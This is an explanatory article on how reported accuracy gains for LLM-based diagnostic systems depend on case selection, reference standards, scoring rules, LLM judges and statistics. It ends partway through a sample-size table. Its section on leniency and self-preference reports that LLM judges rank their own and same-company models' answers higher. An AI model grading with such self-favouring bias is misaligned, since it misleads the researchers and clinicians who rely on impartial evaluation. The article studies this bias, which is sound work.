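# How Reliable Are Accuracy Gains Reported for AI Diagnostic Systems?

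## What a claim of diagnostic accuracy is made of

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model, trained on text and often on images, that answers in ordinary language. Given a description of a patient, it can name a disease or rank several. Many research groups and companies now build diagnostic systems on this ability. The papers that introduce these systems usually report accuracy, which is the share of test cases in which the system's answer agrees with the diagnosis the researchers consider correct.

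A typical claim reads "our system reaches 80 percent and beats the best earlier method by 7 points". These numbers depend on how the researchers built the system, which cases they chose and how many, and how much of each patient's record they provided. They also depend on which diagnosis counted as correct, how closely an answer had to match it, and which earlier method was run for comparison. Several of these decisions can shift the 80 percent figure by much more than 7 points.

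*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reports on test accuracy, defines two standard measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the test identifies as having it, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test identifies as not having it. People who evaluate medical tests have long known that both measures vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had. Developers of LLM systems that choose among many diseases usually report one overall accuracy instead, but that figure varies for the same reasons.

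### What "the system" can mean

The simplest LLM diagnostic system is a single general-purpose model with a prompt, the written instructions that precede the case. The prompt may only ask for a diagnosis, or it may also ask for step-by-step reasoning first (a chain-of-thought prompt) or include a few solved cases as examples (a few-shot prompt). The model is the same whichever prompt is used.

Some developers fine-tune a general model, which means training it further on medical material. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Physician-AI Relationship*, built DxDirector-7B this way from Llama-2-7B, a small open model. They first trained it on clinical guidelines, 16.1 million paper abstracts and 5 million full papers. They then trained it on 10,178 worked consultations, produced from exam questions using two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Finally, they used a reward that favoured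 lines of questioning that led to correct answers and, among those, the ones that required the least work from a physician.

Retrieval systems search guidelines, journals or earlier cases and pass what they find to the model together with the patient's record. The survey *Generative AI for Healthcare* (2025) includes one such system, JMLR, whose developers trained the search component and the language model jointly. In *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), the researchers used rewards to train the whole process of searching and reasoning.

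A multi-agent system runs several instances of a language model in different roles and combines their output. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which every role runs on the same underlying model. The first instance reads the case and selects up to five specialties from a list of 43. Each specialist instance then edits the case, for example by replacing "fever present" with "no fever", and the software measures how much the probability of the diagnosis changes. The instances exchange arguments in rounds until at least three quarters of them name the same disease. If they never reach that level of agreement, a final instance chooses the diagnosis.

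In practice the types overlap. *HeartAgent* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines four roles with a search of 109 cardiology guidelines, 10 textbooks, Wikipedia, the PubMed literature database and a library of 4,000 earlier patient notes.

The workflow built around a model can affect accuracy more than the model itself. In *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026), the developers of a commercial system tested one 7-billion-parameter model twice on DiagnosisArena, a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases with a scoring procedure). The model scored 23.99 percent alone and 60.14 percent inside their multi-step workflow. The developers measured this themselves, but it shows why the model's name is a poor description of what they tested.

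### The cases and the information shown

A paper by You and colleagues tests one multi-agent method on three datasets, so its results show how accuracy varies with the cases. The first dataset, MIMIC-CDM-FI, holds emergency cases from a Boston hospital, and every patient has one of four abdominal diseases: appendicitis, cholecystitis, diverticulitis or pancreatitis. MedCaseReasoning contains published case reports, many of them complex or rare. ER-Reason comes from the emergency department of a San Francisco hospital. The table gives accuracy in percent for a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, with two kinds of prompt and with the multi-agent method, and for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini with the multi-agent method.

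| Model and method | MIMIC-CDM-FI | MedCaseReasoning | ER-Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, chain-of-thought prompt | 50.9 | 18.0 | 8.4 |
| Llama, few-shot prompt | 71.3 | 17.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama, multi-agent system | 75.4 | 22.7 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5 mini, multi-agent system | 93.6 | 66.0 | 26.7 |

With GPT-5 mini, the same system is 94 percent or 27 percent accurate. Part of the difference comes from case mix, the range and proportions of diseases, severities and healthy people in a dataset. You and colleagues drew equal numbers of the four abdominal diseases and included nobody whose stomach pain had a harmless cause, neither of which an emergency physician can assume. Bossuyt and colleagues warn of a related distortion in ordinary test studies, where comparing sick patients only with healthy volunteers may give estimates that do not hold in clinical use.

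The figure on ER-Reason is also low because the correct answers there are often broad labels such as "fever, unspecified fever cause", so a system that names a specific disease can be marked wrong for being too specific. You et al. found that medgemma, a medical model with only 4 billion parameters, also reached 26.7 percent there once its prompt contained solved examples. Such examples show how broad an answer should be, and matching that breadth is hardly a measure of medical skill.

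Even a dataset's name can mislead. Zhou and colleagues also report results on "MIMIC", but they used 200 heart patients with 56 types of disease from the same hospital's records. Their scores can hardly be compared with those of You and colleagues.

Researchers must also decide what information the system receives. Many tests supply the full record, including laboratory values and imaging reports, and an imaging report can come close to naming the disease. Xu and colleagues instead started the system with a vague complaint in the patient's own words. It had to request examinations and tests, and GPT-4o, playing the physician, supplied the results from the record. *Beyond the Individual* (2026) makes a similar change to the ClinicalBench benchmark, whose original version provides the complete record after the consultation. The paper therefore reports accuracy "under the clinical intake setting",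 which is not comparable with scores from the original version. For the same reason, *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026) separates queries containing only photographs from those that also included text from the consultation notes.

### The reference standard

Measuring diagnostic accuracy requires a reference standard, which is the diagnosis that researchers count as correct when they score the answers, together with the procedure that established it. Bossuyt and colleagues define it as the best available method and reserve the term "gold standard" for a method free of error, which medicine seldom has. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* concludes that when nobody can diagnose the disease with certainty, a study can only establish how well the test and the reference standard agree.

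The importance of the standard is easiest to see when researchers have two to choose from. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used expert panels to establish the diagnoses in 539 cases from a public hospital in South Africa, then scored both the models and the hospital's routine ward diagnoses against the panels. If the ward diagnoses had been the standard, the ward doctors would have been right every time by definition, and a model that corrected one of their mistakes would have been marked wrong. The panels were fallible too. The paper reports evidence, from disputed cases that went to the most senior panels, that the combined diagnoses of several models were better than those of the expert panels.

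Reported accuracy also depends on the scoring rule. On one set of pathology cases in *CaseScope* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 37.8 percent when only an exact answer counted and 55.1 percent when the correct diagnosis could be any of its first three suggestions (top-3 accuracy).

### The baseline and the size of the gain

The second half of the claim, "beats the best earlier method by 7 points", depends on the baseline, which is the system, method or group of physicians that the researchers compare the new system with. In the first column of the table above, Llama scores 24.5 points higher with the multi-agent method than with the chain-of-thought prompt, but only 4.1 points higher than with the few-shot prompt. Both figures are correct, but the second is more useful because anybody can add a few solved cases to a prompt, and an elaborate system should at least beat that.

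A baseline can also come from an earlier study. Xu and colleagues report that DxDirector-7B diagnosed 38.4 percent of difficult published cases, against 32.5 percent for physicians. They took the physicians' figure from an earlier paper but rewrote the cases for their own test so that each began with only a complaint. The 5.9-point gap may reflect this difference in procedure as much as any difference in skill.

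The same improvement can be reported in three ways, and a writer can choose the one that gives the largest number. In the imagined claim, accuracy rises from 73 percent with the earlier method to 80 percent. That is a gain of 7 percentage points, the difference between the two scores. It is also a relative gain of 9.6 percent, which is the difference divided by the baseline of 73. Because the error rate falls from 27 to 20 percent, the result can also be reported as 26 percent fewer errors.

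Papers often use a percent sign for both relative gains and gains in percentage points. Zhou and colleagues state in their abstract that HeartAgent improved top-3 accuracy by "over 36%" on MIMIC. With MedGemma-27B as the underlying model, the score rose 21.2 points, from 37.7 percent under a chain-of-thought prompt to 58.9 percent. HeartAgent's best score with any model on that dataset was 60.0 percent, so a gain of 36 points over these baselines was impossible, and the figure in the abstract must be a relative gain. By contrast, the average improvement of 13.2 percent that You and colleagues report for Llama is in points. Its accuracy rose from 25.8 to 39.0 percent, a relative gain of 51 percent. Comparing the printed figures of 36 and 13 percent directly would therefore be misleading.

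The fewer the cases, the more easily chance can produce a gap in accuracy. You et al. tested Llama on 80 cases from MIMIC-CDM-FI, where 4.1 points amount to about three patients, a difference that chance alone can produce. They tested GPT-5 mini on only about 50 cases per dataset because of the cost.

### Public and self-collected datasets

Other researchers can obtain a public dataset and test on it, though they must sometimes accept conditions first, as with the MIMIC hospital records. A self-collected dataset is one that a study's authors gathered themselves, usually from their own hospital, and usually do not release. Many papers use both. Zhou and colleagues tested HeartAgent on the 200 MIMIC patients, 300 patients from the University of Minnesota, and 30 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Xu and colleagues used four public datasets and 160 cases from a large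 Chinese hospital.

Public cases allow a direct comparison because a rival group can run its own system on the same cases and dispute the result. However, the cases or their answers may have been in a model's training data (contamination). Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing recent cases. *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) used 207 radiology case reports, along with two other test sets, from cases that appeared after the training data of every tested model ended. This protection weakens as newer models are trained on newer text.

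Records that have never left a hospital are much less likely to be in any training data, but outsiders must take results based on them on trust. The Minnesota notes cannot be shared because of patient privacy, so nobody else can inspect the reference diagnoses or test another system on the notes. Privacy rules also prevented Zhou and colleagues from running commercial models on either set of patient records. They could therefore compare HeartAgent with GPT-5 and its peers, the strongest available baselines, only on their smallest dataset, a set of 30 journal cases.

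### Development cases and test cases

A system's final test should use cases that played no part in building it. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a reporting guideline, distinguishes the test set from the training set, which the model learns from, and the tuning set, which developers use to choose settings and compare versions. Training and tuning cases together are called development cases. A test set is internal if developers held it back from the same pool of patients as the development cases, and external if it comes from another period, place or population. Testing on an external set is called external validation.

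Zhou and colleagues drew HeartAgent's library of 4,000 notes from MIMIC and made sure that no patient had notes in both the library and the test set. The MIMIC test is still internal, because the patients attended the same hospital and their notes are written in a similar style. On the external Minnesota test, top-3 accuracy was 56.0 to 59.2 percent, depending on the underlying model, which is close to the 57.5 to 60.0 percent on MIMIC. The two results together are better evidence than either alone. One of DxDirector-7B's tests was easier, because Xu and colleagues took its licensing-exam questions from the same collection as the questions on which the model's training consultations were based.

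A prompt-based system needs no training, but if its developers adjust prompts or settings after seeing results, the cases behind those results are development cases. You and colleagues examined their settings on 30 cases from the test portion of MedCaseReasoning and found that accuracy peaked at the values they had adopted. This does not prove that they chose the values on those cases, but if they did, results on such cases would overstate the system's accuracy.

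Older work on medical images gives some idea of how much the origin of the test set can matter. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, a review, found a pooled sensitivity of 0.94 across 14 studies with internal test sets and 0.85 across 16 studies with external ones, while specificity barely differed. This 9-point gap is larger than the 7 points in the imagined claim, but it only suggests an effect of the test set's origin, because the two groups contain different studies and their confidence intervals (the ranges of true values reasonably compatible with the results) overlap.

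### From exam questions to patient care

Researchers have the most control when they test AI systems on exam questions or published case reports, where the text is fixed and the answer is known. They also compare competing systems on the same cases. Tests on patient records are closer to practice. Developers use records from their own hospitals, and independent groups test finished systems on records the developers did not choose. Other studies compare systems with physicians. The studies closest to care are trials and observational studies in which clinicians or patients use a system while the diagnosis is still open.

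## How a diagnosis is scored as right or wrong

Suppose a biopsy shows that a patient has lupus nephritis, a kidney inflammation caused by the autoimmune disease systemic lupus erythematosus. A diagnostic system answers "systemic lupus erythematosus". The answer is true, but it leaves out the kidney inflammation, which affects treatment. The table applies seven common scoring rules to this case.

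| Scoring rule | What the scorer compares | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | The option picked from a list | Right, if lupus nephritis is the only form of lupus on offer |
| Exact match | The two names, letter by letter | Wrong |
| Disease codes | The codes M32.14 and M32.9 in the American ICD-10-CM system | Wrong on the full code, right on the first three characters |
| Top-3 accuracy | The reference and the first three suggestions | Right, if "lupus nephritis" comes second or third |
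| Physician rubric | Closeness in meaning, on a five-level scale | Probably 4 out of 5 |
| Text similarity | Shared words (here by the ROUGE-1 formula) | 0.4 out of 1 |
| LLM judge | Meaning, as assessed by another language model | Right or wrong, depending on the judge's instructions |

### Options, names and codes

Multiple choice is the easiest format to score, but it also makes the task easier for the system. The options rule out most diseases, and random guessing among four options is right 25 percent of the time. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the same 1,035 cases with and without options. Average accuracy was 76.9 percent with options and 57.0 percent without. The drop varied between models, so the format can change their ranking. On 100 public dermatology cases, gpt-oss-20b scored 3 points higher than MedGemma-27B with options and 8 points lower without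 them.

Exact-match scoring is easy to run and requires no judgment, but it marks synonyms as wrong. This causes few scoring errors when the system has to copy its answer from a list. In *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support*, models chose from such a list for each of the 207 radiology cases. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.6, then classified only 18 of their 358 errors as the right disease in other words. A system that answers in free text can phrase a correct diagnosis in many more ways, so this figure does not apply to it.

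Different names for one disease share a disease code, so comparing codes handles synonyms, but researchers must decide how many characters have to match. Some prefer to compare the written diagnoses. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of primary care cases, physicians scored the wording of each diagnosis and ignored any code submitted with it. They also applied a looser standard, under which an answer was correct if it matched any disease in the reference differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain the patient's condition.

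### Lists, grades and shared words

Top-k accuracy, also called Recall@k, extends the top-3 measure to the first k suggestions, so it never falls as k grows. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, tested AMIE, a Google system, on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. AMIE put the correct diagnosis first in 29 percent of cases and among its first ten suggestions in 59 percent. The top-10 figure is relevant to a physician who wants to be reminded of possibilities, and the top-1 figure to a patient who acts on the first answer.

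This rule does not penalize wrong suggestions, although each might lead to an unnecessary test. It can also favor a system that lists more diagnoses than the baseline. The clinicians in the AMIE study listed a median of six diagnoses, so McDuff and colleagues repeated the analysis after shortening AMIE's list to match the clinician's in each case. AMIE's accuracy stayed at about 59 percent.

Graded rubrics keep more information than marking a diagnosis right or wrong. McDuff and colleagues asked specialists to score lists of diagnoses on an established five-level scale. A list scores 5 if it includes the correct diagnosis, 4 if it includes something very close, 3 if it includes something related that might have helped, 2 if it includes only something related but unlikely to help, and 1 if nothing is related. To report accuracy from such a scale, researchers still have to choose the lowest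 score that counts as correct. This also applies to the five-level rubric that Microsoft's researchers used for their DxO system. The lupus answer is wrong if only a 5 counts, but probably right if a 4 is enough. Even the top level is open to interpretation. Only 54 percent of AMIE's lists scored 5, although 59 percent contained the correct diagnosis when measured by top-10 accuracy.

In *ASCENT*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) classify each answer as a correct match, too specific, too broad or unrelated. Their example of a too-broad answer is "glomerulonephritis", the general term for inflammation of the kidney's filters, when the reference diagnosis is lupus nephritis.

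Text-similarity scores are weak because they involve no medical judgement. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, then matches it with the most similar word in the other text. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, object that all three measure similarity of wording rather than medical correctness. In the invented case, "systemic lupus erythematosus" has a ROUGE-1 score of 0.4 against "lupus nephritis", while "no lupus nephritis", which denies the diagnosis, scores 0.8.

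### Predictive value and missing healthy patients

When a system answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has sepsis, a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish missed cases from false alarms, so researchers report sensitivity and specificity separately. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, which is what a patient with a positive result wants to know.

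These measures can differ greatly for the same system. *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models* used an LLM to mark which of about 400 signs and symptoms appeared in each of 303 admission notes. The LLM's accuracy was 99.3 percent, but its sensitivity was 69.7 percent, its balanced accuracy 84.6 percent and its positive predictive value 68.4 percent. These figures imply that the average note contained only about 1 percent of the signs and symptoms. Software that marked every one of them absent in every note would therefore have been about 99 percent accurate.

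Positive predictive value also depends on prevalence, the share of the tested people who have the disease:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If a system with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity tests 1,000 patients, half of whom are ill, it correctly flags 450 of the 500 ill patients and wrongly flags 50 of the 500 healthy ones. A positive result is then right 90 percent of the time. If only 2 percent of the patients are ill, the system correctly flags 18 of the 20 ill patients and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 healthy ones, so only 18 of its 116 positive results are right, or about 16 percent. The system has the same sensitivity and specificity in both cases, but a larger share of its positive results are wrong in the second because far more of the patients are healthy.

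The same arithmetic applies to software that checks other software. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) estimates that only 25 percent of the best tested judge's warnings would be correct if 1 percent of an AI system's actions were faulty, rising to 63 percent if 5 percent were faulty.

A false-alarm rate is the number of healthy people flagged divided by the number of healthy people tested, so researchers cannot calculate it from a dataset that contains only ill patients. They can use the set of four abdominal diseases described earlier to count how often a system mistakes pancreatitis for appendicitis, but not how often it would diagnose appendicitis in somebody with harmless stomach pain. A system that always names one of the four diseases could score 94 percent on that set and still give every healthy person a serious diagnosis.

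### All-or-nothing scoring: the study by Rao and colleagues

When a question has several correct answers, how graders score partly correct responses can decide the result. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, April 2026) tested 21 general-purpose models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case unfolds in stages, with questions that ask for every option that applies on the differential diagnosis, the choice of tests, the final diagnosis, treatment and miscellaneous points. Each model worked through each case three times, which produced 16,254 responses. Medical students matched the free-text responses to the options and gave full credit only if a response included every correct option and no incorrect one.

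Overall accuracy was between 81 and 90 percent, and the models did best on the final diagnosis. On the differential diagnosis, however, the failure rate (the share of questions a model did not answer completely correctly) often exceeded 0.80. In an announcement by Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, lead author Arya Rao said the models are great at naming a final diagnosis once the data are complete but struggle at the open-ended start of a case.

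Much of this contrast comes from the all-or-nothing rule. In the paper's regression analysis, accuracy was 8 points below the comparison category on differential questions and 13 points above it on final-diagnosis questions, a gap of 21 points. If accuracy had also been scored all-or-nothing, a failure rate above 0.80 would mean accuracy below 20 percent on differential questions and, adding the 21-point gap, roughly 40 percent at most on final diagnoses. No model could then have reached 81 percent overall, so the accuracy figures must include partial credit. According to a commentary on the website Peter Attia MD, accuracy on differential questions was about 75 percent.

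A model can judge 75 percent of options correctly and still fail more than 80 percent of questions, because one misjudged option fails the whole question. If a question has six options and the model judges each correctly with a probability of 0.75, the chance of getting all six right is 0.75 to the sixth power, or 18 percent, so the failure rate is 82 percent. With only one option, the failure rate would be 25 percent. This is only an illustration, since real options are not independent of one another, but it shows why questions with many options have much higher failure rates under this rule.

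The models were weakest at differential diagnosis by either measure, though the failure rate makes the weakness look much larger than it is. It is also unclear how a physician would have done, since Rao and colleagues tested none and two competent physicians could list different diseases as worth considering. The researchers also left the models' optional reasoning settings off and describe the results as a baseline, not the best the models could achieve.

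The paper introduces a summary measure, PrIME-LLM, to reward balanced performance. It plots a model's accuracy at the five stages on the five spokes of a radar chart, joins the points, and divides the enclosed area by the area for perfect scores. With accuracies a₁ to a₅ in order around the chart, this comes to:

PrIME-LLM = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

The models scored from 0.64 to 0.78, a wider spread than in plain accuracy, with Grok 4 at the top. The formula widens the spread because it multiplies accuracies in pairs, so a model that is equally accurate at every stage receives the square of its accuracy. An accuracy of 0.81 becomes 0.66 and 0.90 becomes 0.81, so squaring alone turns a 9-point range into a 15-point one. The two measures also rank the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Rao and colleagues nevertheless take the wider spread as a sign that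 the measure reveals differences that plain accuracy obscures.

The overall score also depends on the order of the spokes, which is hard to justify. A model with perfect scores at three stages and 0.5 at the other two gets 0.65 overall if the two weak stages are next to each other on the chart, and 0.60 if they are not.

### How well LLM judges agree with physicians

Physicians cannot read every answer in a test with thousands of cases, so many researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an answer matches the reference standard. Li and colleagues reviewed 134 healthcare studies that used LLM judges for various tasks, and 90 of them used at least one OpenAI model as a judge.

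Studies give their judges different information. McDuff and colleagues asked theirs whether a suggested diagnosis was correct, yes or no. Fang and colleagues gave theirs the original multiple-choice options, without the answer key, and asked which option the answer described. This way, "systemic lupus erythematosus" would probably be counted as lupus nephritis, so even the accuracy they report "without options" depends partly on the options.

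To check a judge, researchers have physicians score some of the same answers. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of identical verdicts, but some verdicts will match by chance. If two scorers each accept 90 percent of answers at random, they will agree 82 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

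*Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) checked Llama-3-70B as a judge of radiology diagnoses, and Fang and colleagues checked GPT-5-mini. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* covers answers to the public's questions about eye problems, a related task with a larger sample.

| Study | Answers checked | Judge and physicians | Physicians with each other |
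|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 140 | 88% | 100% (on 20 answers) |
| Fang and colleagues | 70 | 81%, κ 0.72 | 85%, κ 0.75 |
| *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* | 640 | 90%, κ 0.79 (senior specialist) | 84%, κ 0.66 |

In the two studies that report kappa, the judge agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other, or better. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025), the judge matched the physicians' consensus on every diagnosis checked, while individual physicians matched it 92.7 percent of the time. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* reports that the LLM jury in the South African study came closer to the expert panels than a second human panel did. The judge used by McDuff and colleagues agreed less well with human raters, with a kappa of 0.63.

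Judges work best on narrow tasks. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), judges identified the diagnoses in a response and recorded each one's position in the list, among other tasks. A clinician found that at least 95 percent of what each judge reported was correct, and that each judge reported at least 96 percent of what it should have.

Judges have more trouble deciding whether an answer is specific enough. Across 13 studies in the review by Li and colleagues, the judges' agreement with experts ranged from 66 to 96 percent, with a median of 83. The lowest figure came from a task that required labeling medical terms as correct, too broad, too narrow or unrelated, the same difficulty as in the lupus case. Choi and colleagues had two OpenAI models judge the same 313 answer-reference pairs. One model labeled an answer correct and the other labeled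 it unrelated in only about two pairs, so most of their disagreements were about how broad or specific an answer was.

Averages can also hide disagreement. *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support* compares models' grades with physicians' grades on 1,315 answers about diagnosis and treatment. For diagnosis, most models had a median error of zero on a five-point scale, yet agreement between pairs of models was as low as κ = 0.29. Both can be true because a model that grades too harshly as often as too generously has a median error near zero.

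There is also evidence against relying on AI judges. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study at several hospitals in which AI judges' ratings differed substantially from those of more than 400 physicians, and another in which combining several judges brought little improvement. A judge validated on one set of answers therefore needs to be validated again when the cases or the criteria change.

### Leniency and self-preference

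The judge in the study by Fang and colleagues was too lenient, which the overall agreement does not show. It rarely rejected a valid match, but the physicians confirmed only 68.7 percent of the matches it accepted. The models' true accuracy without options was therefore probably below 57 percent, but how far below is uncertain because the judge scored only the answers that simpler software could not settle.

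A judge this lenient can still agree with physicians on most decisions. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compares five candidate judges with physicians on 6,853 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. Physicians marked the criterion as met in 77 percent of these decisions, so a judge that marked every criterion as met would reach 77 percent agreement and catch no failures. The lenient candidates agreed with physicians almost perfectly on criteria that answers had met but did badly on those they had not. Researchers should therefore report agreement separately for met and unmet criteria.

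A judge that is equally lenient towards all systems raises their scores and narrows the gaps between them. If it accepts every correct answer and 20 percent of the wrong ones, systems with true accuracies of 60 and 70 percent score 68 and 76 percent. Unequal leniency is worse for a comparison because it can create a gap between equally accurate systems. For example, a judge that accepts broad answers raises the scores of systems that give them more often.

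A judge model may also favour its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question, without seeing which model had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It persisted when the researchers removed the scoring criteria, and revealing the models' names reduced it only slightly. Judges also ranked answers from their own company's models 1.27 places higher, though this figure includes their own answers.

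These judges ranked long answers by overall quality, without a reference diagnosis. Matching a short diagnosis to a reference depends less on taste, so the bias may be smaller there. Fang and colleagues found no sign of it. Their judge agreed with physicians on 78.9 percent of ratings for its own model's answers and 81.0 percent for the others, but the comparison included only ten answers from the judge's own model. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, an apparent preference for the judge's own model family disappeared once the researchers accounted for the type of error.

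The simplest precaution is to choose a judge unrelated to any system in the test. Kim and colleagues used Llama-3-70B as the judge, although it was also one of the 16 systems tested and finished second. They widened their confidence intervals to allow for the judge's errors. Wider intervals account for random errors, but they do not correct scores that are consistently skewed because the judge is lenient or favors some systems.

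### Where physicians disagree

Physicians disagree about whether some answers are correct, which limits the precision of any accuracy figure. The two physicians who checked answers for Fang and colleagues disagreed on about 15 percent of them. At that rate, two physicians who each scored a whole test could report accuracies up to 15 percentage points apart if one were always stricter, or identical accuracies if their disagreements cancelled out. In the ophthalmology study, the senior specialist was stricter, giving lower average marks for accuracy than the trainee.

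Errors in the reference standard also limit how high an accurate system can score. If 10 of 100 reference diagnoses are wrong, a system that diagnoses all 100 cases correctly scores only 90 percent.

The choice of whose opinion counts can matter even more. Li and colleagues describe a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83 percent of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51 percent. Results from different research groups are therefore hard to compare even when the cases are the same. McDuff and colleagues re-examined 70 cases from an earlier study of GPT-4 and obtained different accuracy figures. They write that this is probably because raters can disagree about whether a diagnosis is specific enough. A new system's score should be compared with a published one only if the same scorers have marked both systems' answers without knowing which system wrote which.

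## What a small number of cases can and cannot show

Researchers who test a diagnostic system on 50 patients usually want to know how it would perform on thousands of similar patients. A different 50 patients would have produced a somewhat different score. Statistical methods can estimate the likely size of these chance differences, but they assume the tested patients resemble a random sample of the patients the researchers care about.

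### The uncertainty in a single score

A system that diagnoses 40 of 50 cases correctly has a measured accuracy of 80 percent. Its true accuracy, the share it would get right among all such patients, could be higher or lower, and a 95 percent confidence interval gives a plausible range. If researchers repeated the test many times with new patients and calculated an interval each time, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true accuracy. The Wilson interval is a good choice for a share of correct answers:

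limits = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured accuracy, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. For 40 correct answers out of 50, the interval runs from 67 to 89 percent. For 400 out of 500, it runs from 76 to 83 percent. Ten times as many cases narrow the interval only to about a third of its width, because the width is roughly proportional to 1/√n.

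Many papers use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which states that the average of many independent results approximately follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. They simulated 80,000 tests of 3 to 100 questions, each with a known true accuracy, and counted how often the intervals contained it. With 100 questions, the formula's 95 percent intervals did so only 92.5 percent of the time. The bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly resamples the observed results, also fell short. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian alternative performed well even on small tests.

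Bowyer and colleagues accept that the simple formula works when its assumptions hold, but argue that it is hard to tell in advance how many cases are enough, and that the better methods are just as easy to apply and no worse on large sets. The choice hardly matters for 40 correct answers out of 50, where the simple formula gives 69 to 91 percent. It matters much more when a score is perfect. For 30 correct answers out of 30, the simple formula gives an interval of zero width, which would mean the system never errs, while the Wilson interval runs from 89 to 100 percent.

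### Comparing two systems on the same cases

Suppose the imagined gain from 73 to 80 percent comes from a test on 100 cases. The Wilson intervals are 64 to 81 percent for the baseline and 71 to 87 percent for the new system. They overlap, but this does not settle the matter, because both systems answered the same cases. A case that is hard for one system is often hard for the other, and a paired comparison, which looks at the two answers case by case, removes much of this shared variation. The results might look like this:

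| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New system right | 68 | 12 |
| New system wrong | 5 | 15 |

McNemar's exact test uses only the 17 cases in which one system was right and the other wrong. If the systems were equally accurate, each of these cases would be as likely to favor one as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of 5 or fewer heads in 17 tosses is 9,402 in 131,072, or 7.2 percent. Doubling it, because the baseline could equally have come out ahead, gives a p-value of 0.14. Two equally accurate systems would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in seven. The 7-point gain is therefore not statistically significant by the conventional threshold of p below 0.05.

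The test is inconclusive and does not show that the systems are equally good. An approximate 95 percent interval for the gain runs from 1 point worse to 15 points better.

The same 7-point gain is more convincing when the two systems disagree on fewer cases. If the new system alone were right in 8 cases and the baseline alone in 1, p would be 0.04. If those counts were 27 and 20, p would be about 0.4. Readers cannot tell these situations apart from the two accuracies, so papers should also report how many cases each system alone got right.

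The exact test is conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) found in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* that its false-alarm rate was barely above 3 percent even with 100 pairs, although the test allows 5 percent. They recommend a version called mid-p, which subtracts from the p-value the probability of the exact split observed. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5 percent in the 9,595 scenarios they examined. According to *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating clinical AI, researchers often prefer mid-p for small samples. In the example, mid-p lowers p from 0.14 to 0.096, which is still not significant.

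A paired comparison, which compares two systems' results case by case, can detect smaller differences without requiring more cases. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with 164 programming problems and an assumed accuracy of 50 percent. Two models must differ by about 11 points to reach significance if researchers treat their scores as unrelated, but by only about 8 points in a paired comparison.

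### How many cases a comparison needs

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80 percent. For a paired comparison, the required number of cases depends on the gain g and on the share of cases d in which exactly one system is right:

n = [(1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²)) / g]²

This formula is standard in medicine. Researchers in Nairobi used it to plan the comparison of two screening tools reported in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*. If the systems disagree on a fifth of the cases, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 630 cases. The table gives the number of cases needed for other rates of disagreement and sizes of gain, rounded to the nearest ten.

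| True gain | Disagreement on 10% of cases | On 20% | On 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 870 | 1,740 | 2,610 |
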